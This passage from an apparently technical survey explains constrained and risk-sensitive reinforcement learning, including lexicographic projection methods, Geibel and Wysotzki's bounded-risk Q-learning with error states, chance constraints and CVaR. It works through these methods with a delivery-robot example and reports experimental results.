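Tercan and Prabhu also tested the projection method on the fruit tree, where threshold Q-learning had failed. The agent chooses left or right five times to reach a fruit. The objectives are the six nutrients, and their thresholds describe the desired fruit. With a suitable angle $\Delta$, the projection method learned to reach that fruit, while projection onto half-spaces failed. This is the best evidence for the cone, though it comes from three runs per setting and the result was sensitive to $\Delta$. They expect a more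 stable policy gradient algorithm to reduce this sensitivity.

In the published procedure, the agent compares each threshold with the return of the latest episode. That is adequate for a maze without randomness. But the robot's battery return in one shift is either 0 or 1, so the agent would work on the battery after every stranding and on parcels after every successful shift, whether the threshold was 0.95 or 0.50. To apply the designer's threshold to the average return, the agent would have to average over many episodes.

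### Projection without thresholds

Qiu and colleagues object that both the multiplier method and the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm need thresholds or tolerances that fit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their own method, LPPG-RL, has no thresholds by default. It looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective among the directions that don't reduce any objective to first order:

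$$\min_{\mathbf{d}} |\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{g}_M|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{d} \ge 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,M.$$

The scale of the rewards doesn't affect these constraints, because multiplying a reward by ten changes the length of its gradient but not the direction. This is an advantage for a designer who wants strict ranking. But a threshold such as the robot's 0.95 is a requirement rather than a setting to tune, and LPPG-RL provides no way to specify it.

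Projecting onto one half-space after another may not solve this problem. Suppose the three gradients, from the highest rank to the lowest, are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$. Following the third gradient doesn't harm the first objective, but it harms the second. Projecting it onto the second objective's half-space gives $(-0.48, -0.36, 1)$, which harms the first objective. The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm with $\Delta = 0$ would stop here, although the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ improves the third objective and leaves the other two unchanged.

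LPPG-RL instead uses Dykstra's projection algorithm, a method from the 1980s that cycles through the half-spaces repeatedly. It records what each projection removed and adds it back before projecting onto the same half-space again, so the result converges to the closest permitted direction. In the example, the first coordinate approaches zero, going from −0.48 to −0.17 to −0.06 over three rounds. With three objectives, Qiu and colleagues measured 0.9 milliseconds per search, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. The advantage disappeared as the number of objectives grew, and with 100 objectives both methods took about three seconds.

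If every update followed the lowest-ranked objective, the higher ones might never improve. LPPG-RL therefore draws $N$ at random from 1 to $M$ before each update and solves the problem for only the top $N$ objectives, aiming for the gradient of objective $N$. If the only solution is zero, it moves up the ranking until it finds a nonzero direction. Qiu and colleagues call this technique "subproblem exploration", and it guarantees that some updates aim only at the top objective.

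The convergence theorem for LPPG-RL limits the step size to the smallest value of $2\,\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}/(L_i|\mathbf{d}|^2)$ over the objectives, where $L_i$ measures how quickly the gradient of objective $i$ changes. When objectives conflict, the projection usually ends on the edge of a half-space, where $\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is zero for some objective. The limit is then zero, so the theorem doesn't cover any actual update. The narrower cone was meant to solve this problem. LPPG-RL instead relies on later updates for the higher-ranked objective to undo any harm to that objective.

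### What the measurements support

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that moves across a square map. Its objectives were to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle in the middle, and reach a goal behind the obstacle, in that order of priority. Returns are averaged over ten runs of a million steps each. The best possible values for the first two objectives are 100 and 0.

| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
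|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Projection Algorithm | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic PPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full LPPG-RL learned to go around the obstacle. The other methods cut through it and so collected more from the goal. Yet a strict comparison of these averages would rank LPPG-RL last, because its 98 is less than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to leftover random exploration and count the objective as completed. This is sensible, but it amounts to using a threshold somewhere below 98.

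With two ranked goals, LPPG-RL averaged 587 on the first and 459 on the second. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the ranks, it averaged 591 on the new first goal and 426 on the other, so the ranking does control the behaviour. Without subproblem exploration, the agent got the order wrong, averaging 199 on the first goal and 604 on the second. The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm avoided the obstacle here but didn't reliably reach the second goal. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing thresholds, so the algorithm's result depends partly on how well they chose them.

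Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with 17 motor controls to stay upright first, move forward second and save effort third. They compared LPPG-RL with ordinary PPO trained on the standard weighted sum of these rewards. Over five runs, LPPG-RL scored 108 for forward movement compared with 62 for PPO, and its effort penalty was 16 compared with 27. PPO did slightly better at staying upright, with 571 compared with 543, but this difference is small relative to the variation between runs. They attribute it to the random choice of $N$, which leaves only part of the training for staying upright. The total rewards were almost equal, at 624 and 620, so the ranking mainly changed how the total was divided among the objectives.

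*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz and colleagues, 2024) still uses Q-values, and extends ranked learning with them to continuous actions, such as steering angles. According to Qiu and colleagues, this method can fail when the Q-values of different objectives have different scales, and it needs a computationally intensive grid search over the actions.

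## Risk as the probability of entering an error state

The delivery robot's expected battery return is a probability. Geibel (2001) built a general approach on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the probability of ever reaching a disastrous state below a limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed the approach in more detail and tested it on a control problem from chemical engineering.

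### Disasters as a second value function

An error state is a state that the agent must not enter and that ends the episode, such as an empty battery. Other terminal states are harmless, like the depot at the end of a shift. The risk of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ and following $\pi$ ever enters an error state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(\text{some } s_t \text{ is an error state} \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big).$$

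An agent can learn this probability in the same way as a value. Geibel and Wysotzki add one extra state, to which the agent moves after any terminal state, and charge a cost of 1 for leaving an error state. All other steps cost nothing. An episode with a disaster then has a total cost of exactly 1, and an episode without one has a total cost of 0. The expected total is therefore the probability of disaster, as long as the costs aren't discounted. (Charging the cost on leaving instead of on entering gives the error states themselves a risk of 1, as the definition requires.)

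Risk therefore has its own Bellman equation. For any state $s$ that isn't terminal, the risk of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$ is

$$\bar Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\rho^\pi(s').$$

For the robot that takes a shortcut at each of ten corners, with a 0.02 chance of getting stranded each time, the risk at the last corner is 0.02. At the corner before, it is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0396$, and at the first corner it is 0.183.

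The designer chooses a limit $\omega$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \;\text{ for every starting state } s,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return averaged over the starting states. This is a constrained decision process with a separate limit for each starting state. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, because these are efficient and make the agent predictable, although a policy that randomises may do better. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples of where designers might set such limits, including the crash of a spacecraft, the death of a patient in intensive care and the bankruptcy of an investor.

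### Why a large penalty isn't enough

A designer could instead give the agent a large negative reward for entering an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then can't tell from the penalty alone how probable a disaster will be. For the robot, raising the penalty for a stranding from 40 parcels to 45 cuts the risk from 20% to 1%, because the best policy changes from C to A.

They also object to measuring a disaster on the same scale as the reward. In their example, a chemical plant may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate for the return to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people.

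This second objection is weaker than the first. Any limit above zero accepts some risk in exchange for reward, and an outsider can work out the rate of that trade-off from the resulting policy. But the designer doesn't have to specify the rate in advance. They only have to state an acceptable probability of entering an error state, which a regulator can discuss and an operator can check against the record.

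### Raising the weight on value

The agent learns two tables, one for value ($Q$) and one for risk ($\bar Q$), and ranks its actions by

$$\xi\, Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a),$$

where $\xi$ is a weight on value. If two actions have the same score, it takes the one with the higher value. The search for a good weight goes as follows:

1. Set $\xi$ to 0 and learn until the policy is stable. This gives the policy with the least risk. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the problem has no solution.
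2. Raise $\xi$ by a small amount and continue learning from the current estimates.
3. Repeat step 2 until the risk in some starting state exceeds $\omega$, then go back to the last policy that met the limit.

After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ and cost $c$, the agent updates both tables:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

$$\bar Q(s,a) \leftarrow \bar Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[c + \bar Q(s',a^*) - \bar Q(s,a)\big].$$

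Here $a^*$ is the action that ranks highest in $s'$. Both updates use the action the agent would take next, so the risk estimate describes the policy the agent follows. Threshold Q-learning lacks this property, which is why the robot took all ten shortcuts.

The search over the weight $\xi$ runs between two strict rankings. With $\xi = 0$, the tie-breaking rule makes the agent compare actions by risk first and value second. With a very large $\xi$, value comes first and risk only breaks ties. The weight has the same role as a Lagrange multiplier, but it moves in one direction and then stops, so it can't cycle as a multiplier does and the search ends with a single policy.

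### When the discount factors differ

For a fixed $\xi$, whether the algorithm converges depends on discounting. If value and risk have the same discount factor, the weighted score is the value of a single reward, $\xi r - c$, and the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning apply. The risk is undiscounted, so this condition holds only if the reward is undiscounted too. Convergence then also requires either that every policy eventually ends the episode, or that some policy does and every policy that doesn't has infinite cost.

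If the designer discounts only the reward, a later reward counts for less than an immediate one, but entering an error state counts the same whenever it happens. The best plan may then be to take a risk now and be careful later, but when that time comes, the agent faces the same choice again.

For example, a robot with a faulty battery can either go for a repair, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode safely, or drive on, which gives a reward of 0 but strands it with a probability of 0.01 at each step. With $\xi = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an immediate repair scores −0.5. If the robot expects to get the repair at the next step, driving on scores $-0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 - 0.01 \approx -0.456$, so it puts the repair off. But a robot that always puts the repair off is certain to get stranded eventually, so driving on then scores −1 and an immediate repair is better. The agent may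 therefore switch between the two policies forever.

Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that their algorithm still converges, perhaps to an inferior policy, if the agent can never return to a state it has left. Otherwise the policy may oscillate. In their preliminary experiments, the algorithm tended to switch between sensible policies, and the policies in between were not too bad.

Discounting the risk as well prevents the oscillation, but it understates the danger. The robot that never gets the repair has a discounted risk of about 0.083, although its actual risk is 1. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest using the discounted risk for learning and the undiscounted risk for checking the limit, so the agent keeps two risk estimates. The discounted risk equals the probability of disaster for an agent whose service ends for unrelated reasons with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

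When the return and the risk have the same discount factor, the weighted score leads to the same policies as a penalty of $1/\xi$ for entering an error state. The method is therefore a penalty method in which the search sets the penalty by measuring the risk it leads to.

### A grid with dangerous edges

The first experiment used a 6 by 6 grid with 11 error states along the left and bottom edges. One goal was in the top right corner, far from the error states, and the other had error states on two sides. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching either goal, and $\gamma$ was 0.9, so arriving sooner gave a higher return. Each move had a 0.21 probability of taking the agent in one of the three wrong directions. The limit $\omega$ was 0.13 for every starting square.

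The policy with the least risk kept the risk below the limit in all 25 remaining squares and had a mean value of 0.442. It was very cautious in places. For example, from the third square of the third row, two steps from the nearer goal, the agent walked to the farther one. The policy with the greatest value had a mean of 0.46, but exceeded the limit in two squares near the edges. The search stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, with a policy between these two that met the limit everywhere.

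In this experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki discounted the reward but not the risk, so the policy could have oscillated. It converged because the step size shrank to zero. Learning with the discounted risk led to the same final policy.

The weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 for entering an error state. A penalty of 1, equal in size to the reward for reaching the goal, would probably have led to a policy that broke the limit somewhere. But the mean values of the safest policy and the most rewarding one differ by only 4%, so this experiment shows little about how much value the search can gain within a limit.

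### The feed tank

The second, harder problem is to control the outflow of a tank that collects liquid from other parts of a chemical plant and feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the outflow is 0.8. The inflow is random, averaging 1.8 at the start, 0.2 later on and 1.2 at the end. Over 16 time steps, the agent has to keep the outflow close to 0.8 and the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75. Its reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8. A tank level outside the range counts as an error state and ends the episode.

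An agent that considered only its reward would keep the outflow at 0.8 throughout. With average inflows, the tank's level would then rise from its initial 0.4 to 0.74 after four steps, just below the limit. Because the inflows vary, the level would exceed the limit in roughly three runs out of ten.

Pu Li and colleagues had solved the problem in 2002 by mathematical programming, assuming that the inflows follow a normal distribution and that the tank obeys linear equations. Their solution is open-loop, meaning that it fixes all the outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained an open-loop controller and a closed-loop one, which observes the tank level at each step. Because the open-loop controller doesn't observe the level, and the danger of an overflow is hard to judge from the time alone, they added all of the controller's past outflows to its state, a technique called state augmentation.

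They trained each controller ten times for each limit and tested it on 1,000 runs. The table gives the mean squared deviations, where lower is better:

| Method | Probability of staying in range at least 0.8 | Probability at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pu Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Open-loop learning | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Closed-loop learning | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The closed-loop controller did much better than the mathematical solution, but it also used more information. The open-loop controller is the fairer comparison, and its deviation was 15% lower than the mathematical solution's at the looser limit and 29% higher at the stricter one. So the results don't show that learning beats mathematical programming on this problem. The practical advantage of learning is that it needs only simulated or recorded runs, not the equations of the tank or a normal distribution.

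The learned policies varied in quality, so the largest weight that met the risk limit didn't always give the best policy. Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by comparing all the weights that met the limit and choosing the policy with the highest value. In a version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk they reached was 0.062, so none of their policies would have met a limit of 0.05. They expected that adding information such as the inflow rates to the state would lower the risk.

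### Danger that doesn't show in the return

Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm by Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch that treats risk as variability of the return. It has a parameter between −1 and 1 that is meant to make the agent seek or avoid risk. On the feed tank, the agent learned the same policy at every setting of this parameter, keeping the outflow at 0.8 regardless of the tank's level.

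This is because the policy always has a return of exactly 0, the best possible, so its worst outcome is as good as its best and its return has no variance. The return doesn't include the tank level, so an agent that is cautious only about the return has nothing to avoid. Similarly, all policies on the grid have the same worst outcome, and heading straight for an error state gives no more variance in return than heading straight for a goal.

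This result depends on how Geibel and Wysotzki set up the reward. If an overflow carried a penalty, the return would vary and the parameter could have an effect. But the designer would have to choose the penalty, which Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid. The experiment shows only that variability is the wrong measure of risk when the danger is separate from the reward.

### The robot with a limit of 0.05

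With three policies, we can follow the whole search by hand. The robot's risks are 0.01 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.20 for C, so the scores are

$$A: 6\xi - 0.01, \qquad B: 7\xi - 0.04, \qquad C: 14\xi - 0.20.$$

At $\xi = 0$ the robot follows A. C overtakes A when $8\xi = 0.19$, or $\xi \approx 0.024$. B doesn't overtake A until $\xi = 0.03$, and C is far ahead by then. The search therefore jumps from A to C, whose risk of 0.20 is above the limit of 0.05, and goes back to A. The robot delivers six parcels instead of the seven it could deliver with B, and its risk is only a fifth of the limit.

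The loss can be larger. In Space Traders, with a failed flight as the error state and a 12% limit on the probability of failure, the search starts with indirect flights both ways, which never fail and take 22 units of time. It next tries teleporting out and flying back indirectly, which fails 15% of the time. So the ship keeps the slowest policy, although flying out directly and back indirectly would meet the limit and take 14.5 units.

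Geibel and Wysotzki call their method heuristic and conjecture that a separate weight for each state would give better policies. Separate weights wouldn't help the robot if it chooses among all three policies in a single state, because there would still be only one weight to set.

In *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (2006), Geibel compared four methods on 20 randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. The weighted method did about as well as linear programming, which surprised him because linear programming can find random policies. He found that the linear programming solutions rarely randomised. State augmentation did worst because it made the state space much larger, and the recursion of Gabor and colleagues gave less stable results.

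A problem with dozens of states has many policies, so the gaps between those that a weight can select are probably small. The robot has only three policies, and one of the gaps between them is very large. Geibel concedes that one can construct problems where linear programming beats the weighted method, and the robot's problem is one of them. A designer whose task offers a few very different strategies, such as a short dangerous route and a long safe one, will probably have the same trouble.

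### Learning about disasters without causing them

The agent learns the risk of an error state by entering it. To estimate a risk of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, the robot needs about 475 shifts and gets stranded in about 24 of them, and it must repeat this for each new weight. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable with a real helicopter.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) adopts the definition of error states but tries to keep the agent away from them during training. The agent starts with demonstrations by a safe but mediocre controller and stores the states it has seen. It then makes small random changes to its actions to find better ones. A state counts as risky if it is too far from every stored state, and in risky states, the agent hands control back to the original controller.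 García and Fernández applied the method to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business.

This risk function is either 0 or 1 and measures unfamiliarity rather than the probability of disaster. The agent can therefore use it before anything has gone wrong. But an unfamiliar state may be safe, and the designer cannot set a risk limit such as 0.05. The method also needs a safe controller to start from. In a later survey, García and Fernández (2015) distinguish methods that change what the agent maximises, including Geibel and Wysotzki's, from methods that change how it explores.

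Other researchers have tried to limit the danger at every point of training. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) propose an architecture for doing this, but warn that enforcing safety during training can severely restrict exploration. VentureBeat's *Researchers propose safe reinforcement learning algorithm for dangerous scenarios* reports a similar limit on danger in simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling.

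### From error states to budgets

Many dangers build up gradually. For example, a robot's battery runs out because of everything the robot has done since its last charge. In the 2006 paper, Geibel distinguishes between limiting the average energy used and limiting the probability of using too much in a single run. The second limit, a chance constraint, suits a battery better.

Dmitri Dolgov and Edmund Durfee had proposed a shortcut in 2004, based on Markov's inequality. If a total cost $C$ is never negative, then

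$$\Pr(C \ge b) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{b}.$$

Keeping the average below 5 units is therefore enough to keep the probability of using 100 units of energy below 0.05. This limit is safe but can be much stricter than necessary. A robot that uses 90 units on every run never reaches 100, yet its average is 18 times the limit.

State augmentation gives an exact answer. If the state includes the remaining budget, running out of budget is an error state like any other, and its probability follows the same kind of recursion as Geibel's risk. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses this recursion to guarantee safety when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. For each action in each state, the algorithm calculates the risk from the worst set of probabilities compatible with the samples. It also rounds costs up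 and the starting budget down. With high probability, the calculated risk is then at least as large as the real one for every policy at once, so the agent doesn't need new samples for each policy it considers.

The number of samples this requires is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$|S|\,|A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,m^2}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return. The margin $m$ is how far below the limit the comparison policy's risk must be. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a margin of one percentage point, this is about 42 million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so certifying the risk is what costs so much here. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

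One test of the method used a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of too much overload had to stay below 0.15. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. A baseline that used Markov's inequality returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With far more data, the baseline's return approached 4.455, only 0.2% below the best policy's 4.464, so the main advantage of the exact recursion in this test was that it needed far fewer samples.

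The guarantee assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of limits, including chance constraints, but its solutions may exceed the limit by a small chosen amount. The paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can give a better guarantee unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. A stricter requirement is that the agent must never exceed its budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan and Zhu, proves that a deterministic policy can be optimal in this case if it keeps track of the costs so far.

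### When failure is the cheaper option

A limit on the probability of failure also permits failures up to that limit, and an agent may cause them on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated delivery robot that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.6, using as little effort as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot often gave up near the start, with hardly any effort, and took a long, safe route on the other runs. It met the limit with a low average effort, but many of its failures were deliberate.

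The feed tank controller has the same incentive. Its rewards are zero or negative, and an overflow ends the episode, so later deviations aren't penalized. Geibel and Wysotzki justify this by pointing out that the controller can keep the outflow at 0.8 after the first violation, because further violations don't count. The parcel robot has less incentive to fail deliberately, since it can't deliver anything once stranded.

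Schmid and colleagues propose to minimise only the cost of successful runs, because the amount of battery a drone has used does not matter once it has crashed. If only failed runs were excluded, the agent could avoid a high cost by crashing. They therefore let it exclude any run, successful or not, provided that the successful runs it keeps have a total probability of at least 0.6, so it gains nothing by crashing. The agent decides whether to exclude a run when the run ends, so its state must include the cost so far.

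In four simulated environments, the new formulation reduced the average effort of successful runs by between 1% and 24%. The average over all runs rose because the robot no longer saved effort by giving up. Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. If a failure is reversible, such as an office getting a few degrees too warm, the effort saved by failing should count.

Their method also searches over a weight, in this case the reward for reaching the target safely. In one environment, a short route led through a narrow slit and a long one went around the obstacle. Raising the weight from 16 to 18 increased the probability of success from 0.47 to 0.64, and a weight of 20 increased it to 0.96. To meet a limit exactly, Schmid and colleagues mix the two policies that fall just above and just below it.

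Schmid and colleagues also trained neural networks on the problem, first to reach the target as reliably as possible and then with a gradually lower weight on success. Geibel and Wysotzki's search likewise starts from the least risk. In the environment with the slit, the network never learned to use the short route, and its successful runs took 14% more effort than those found by dynamic programming. Schmid and colleagues suspect that starting from the safest policy made the network too conservative.

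## Other measures of risk under a threshold

Suppose the delivery robot runs flat on half of its shifts and ends the other half with 80% of its charge left. Its expected final charge is 40%. If the operator requires an average of at least 30%, the robot meets the threshold despite failing half of its shifts. Spare charge from one shift raises the average, but it doesn't help the robot when it gets stranded on another.

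Limiting the probability of running flat rules this policy out. But a robot that always comes home with 1% left counts as perfectly safe under this limit, because the probability doesn't reflect how close the robot comes to running flat. Researchers have proposed several other quantities for an agent to limit or maximise. In the battery examples below, the return of a shift is the undiscounted final charge in per cent.

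### The worst case

The strictest measure is the lowest return that a policy can produce with any probability above zero. For the robot above it is 0. Matthias Heger's Q-hat algorithm of 1994 learns this quantity with the rule

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big).$$

A single flat battery sets the estimate to 0, and no number of later good shifts can raise it, because the update uses no step size or averaging.

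The rule ignores how often each outcome happens. A robot that runs flat once in a million shifts has the same worst case as one that runs flat every other shift. If almost every action carries a tiny risk of disaster, the agent either refuses to act or can't tell good actions from bad ones. The agent also can't account for a disaster until it has seen one. If the battery fails once in 1,000 shifts on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 shifts contain no failure, and until one occurs the agent's estimate of the worst case stays too optimistic.

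### Variance and exponential utility

A designer can also subtract a penalty for the variance of the return. To learn the variance, the agent needs the expected square of the return, $M$, as well as the value $V$. For a fixed policy, $M$ has its own recursion:

$$M(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')\big].$$

The variance is then $M - V^2$. For the robot that ends at 80 or 0, $M$ is 3,200 and $V$ is 40, so the variance is 1,600 and the standard deviation is 40.

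Results above the mean raise the variance as much as results equally far below it. A robot that ends half its shifts at 100 and half at 20 also has a variance of 1,600, although it never runs flat. With a weight of 0.03 on the variance, this robot scores $60 - 48 = 12$. A robot that always ends at 20 scores 20, so the agent would prefer it, even though it never does better than the other robot and often does worse. A limit on the variance alone would not rule out bad results either, since a robot that runs flat on every shift has a variance of zero.

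Exponential utility avoids this. It replaces the expected return with

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the return. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk. For small $\beta$, the formula is close to the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. For the robot that ends at 80 or 0, $\beta = -0.01$ gives 32.2, and the approximation gives 32. At $\beta = -0.05$ the approximation breaks down. It gives 0, while the true value is 13.5. The robot that ends at 100 or 20 now always scores higher than the one that always ends at 20, whatever the value of $\beta$, because a higher return always raises the utility.

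*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) explains the measure as a game. An opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the sum of the average return and a penalty as low as possible. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of the changed probabilities from the true ones, divided by the size of $\beta$. At $\beta = -0.05$, the opponent raises the probability of a flat battery from 50% to 98%. The average charge falls to 1.4, the penalty is 12.1, and the sum is again 13.5. A cautious agent therefore prepares for conditions somewhat worse than those it trained in. In one of the paper's tests, agents learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 and then had to balance poles of lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. The ordinary agent's performance dropped markedly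 as the length changed.

A threshold on exponential utility also limits the probability of disaster. With a negative $\beta$, the quantity $e^{\beta R}$ is at least 1 whenever the charge is 0, so

$$\Pr(R \le 0) \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] = e^{\beta J_\beta}.$$

At $\beta = -0.05$, a threshold of 60 keeps the probability of a flat battery below $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Like the limit from Markov's inequality, this threshold is stricter than necessary. If policy B ends at 80 on the 96% of shifts when its battery lasts, its utility is 57.1, which is below the threshold even though its risk of a flat battery is only 4%.

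### Learning with exponentials

The learning rule for exponential utility follows from writing $Z(s,a) = e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation becomes a product instead of a sum:

$$Z(s,a) = e^{\beta r}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Z(s',a')\big].$$

An agent can estimate $Z$ from samples in the usual way. It can't do this directly with $Q$, because the logarithm of an average over a few samples is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. But with $\beta = 1$ and a return of 1,000, the agent would have to store a $Z$ of $e^{1000}$, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. With $\beta = -1$, $Z$ would be so small that the computer would round it to zero.

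In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) train a neural network to learn the logarithm of $Z$ instead of $Z$ itself, and they rescale and clip its gradients. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they compared this method with learning $Z$ directly, for $\beta$ equal to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The direct method found an optimal policy at one of the four settings, and the new method at all four.

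They also show how $\beta$ changes behaviour in a 10 by 10 grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. The penalty is 1 for each move and 10 for a fall, and with probability 0.2 the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. At $\beta = -1$ the agent takes a long way round the cliff, and at $\beta = 1$ it walks along the edge. At $\beta = -10$, direct learning of $Z$ failed even in this small grid, and the agent couldn't reach the goal.

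The larger tests used three simulated bodies: a swimmer, a running animal and a four-legged walker. Each could move in either direction for the same reward, but beyond a certain point on one side, every step added random noise to the reward. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for the first two bodies and 7 for the walker. Over ten runs per method, the new agent spent little time in the noisy region and earned about as much as the other cautious methods. It beat an earlier method based on exponential utility on all three tasks, and on the walker it also beat a method that penalises variability in rewards. But the noise averages zero, so entering the noisy region doesn't lower the average reward, and the tests measure whether an agent avoids variability rather than harm.

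Granados and Pacheco concede that the designer has to tune $\beta$ for each task. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the units of the return. If the designer records charge as a fraction instead of a percentage, $\beta$ has to be 100 times as large to have the same effect.

### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch found a way to make an agent cautious without exponentials. In Q-learning, each update depends on a gap $\delta$ between the fresh estimate and the old one. A positive gap is a pleasant surprise and a negative gap an unpleasant one. Their algorithm gives the two different weights:

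$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \times \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0,\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0.\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. The rule is ordinary Q-learning when $\kappa$ is 0 and approaches Heger's worst-case criterion as $\kappa$ nears 1. The estimates converge with probability one under the usual conditions.

For the robot that ends at 80 or 0, the estimate settles at $40(1-\kappa)$, where the weighted surprises balance. This is 20 when $\kappa = 0.5$ and 4 when $\kappa = 0.9$. A robot that always ends at 30 produces no surprises once the estimate is right, so its value is 30 for every $\kappa$. The agent therefore prefers the certain 30 when $\kappa$ is above 0.25, despite the lower average.

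However, this value is hard to interpret as a threshold because the rule reweights every step. The robot with a 0.02 risk of stranding at each of ten corners has a total risk of 18.3%. If it ends with a charge of 80 when it gets through, its value at the start is about 44 with $\kappa = 0.5$. If it faced the whole 18.3% at a single corner, its value would be about 48. The final charge has the same distribution in both cases, so an operator who cares only about final charge has no reason to treat them differently.

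### The mean of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the robot that ends at 80 or 0, the worst tenth of shifts all end flat, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0. If a robot instead runs flat on 4% of shifts and otherwise ends at 80, the worst ten of every hundred shifts are four that end at 0 and six that end at 80, so the CVaR is 48.

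Many papers apply CVaR to a cost $C$, where high values are bad, such as the charge used. They use the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big]\Big).$$

For the robot with the 4% risk, $C$ is 20 on good shifts and 100 on flat ones. The best $\nu$ is 20, so the formula gives $20 + 10 \times 0.04 \times 80 = 52$, which leaves a charge of 48.

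The agent can learn $\nu$ along with the policy. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it lowers $\nu$ by a small amount after each episode that costs less than $\nu$, and raises it by nine times as much after each episode that costs more, so $\nu$ settles where one episode in ten exceeds it. Yinlam Chow and colleagues combine this formula with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the CVaR below a limit. Because whether an episode will exceed $\nu$ depends on what it has cost so far, they also add a running quantity from the CVaR calculation to the state (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, *Sauté RL*, 2022).

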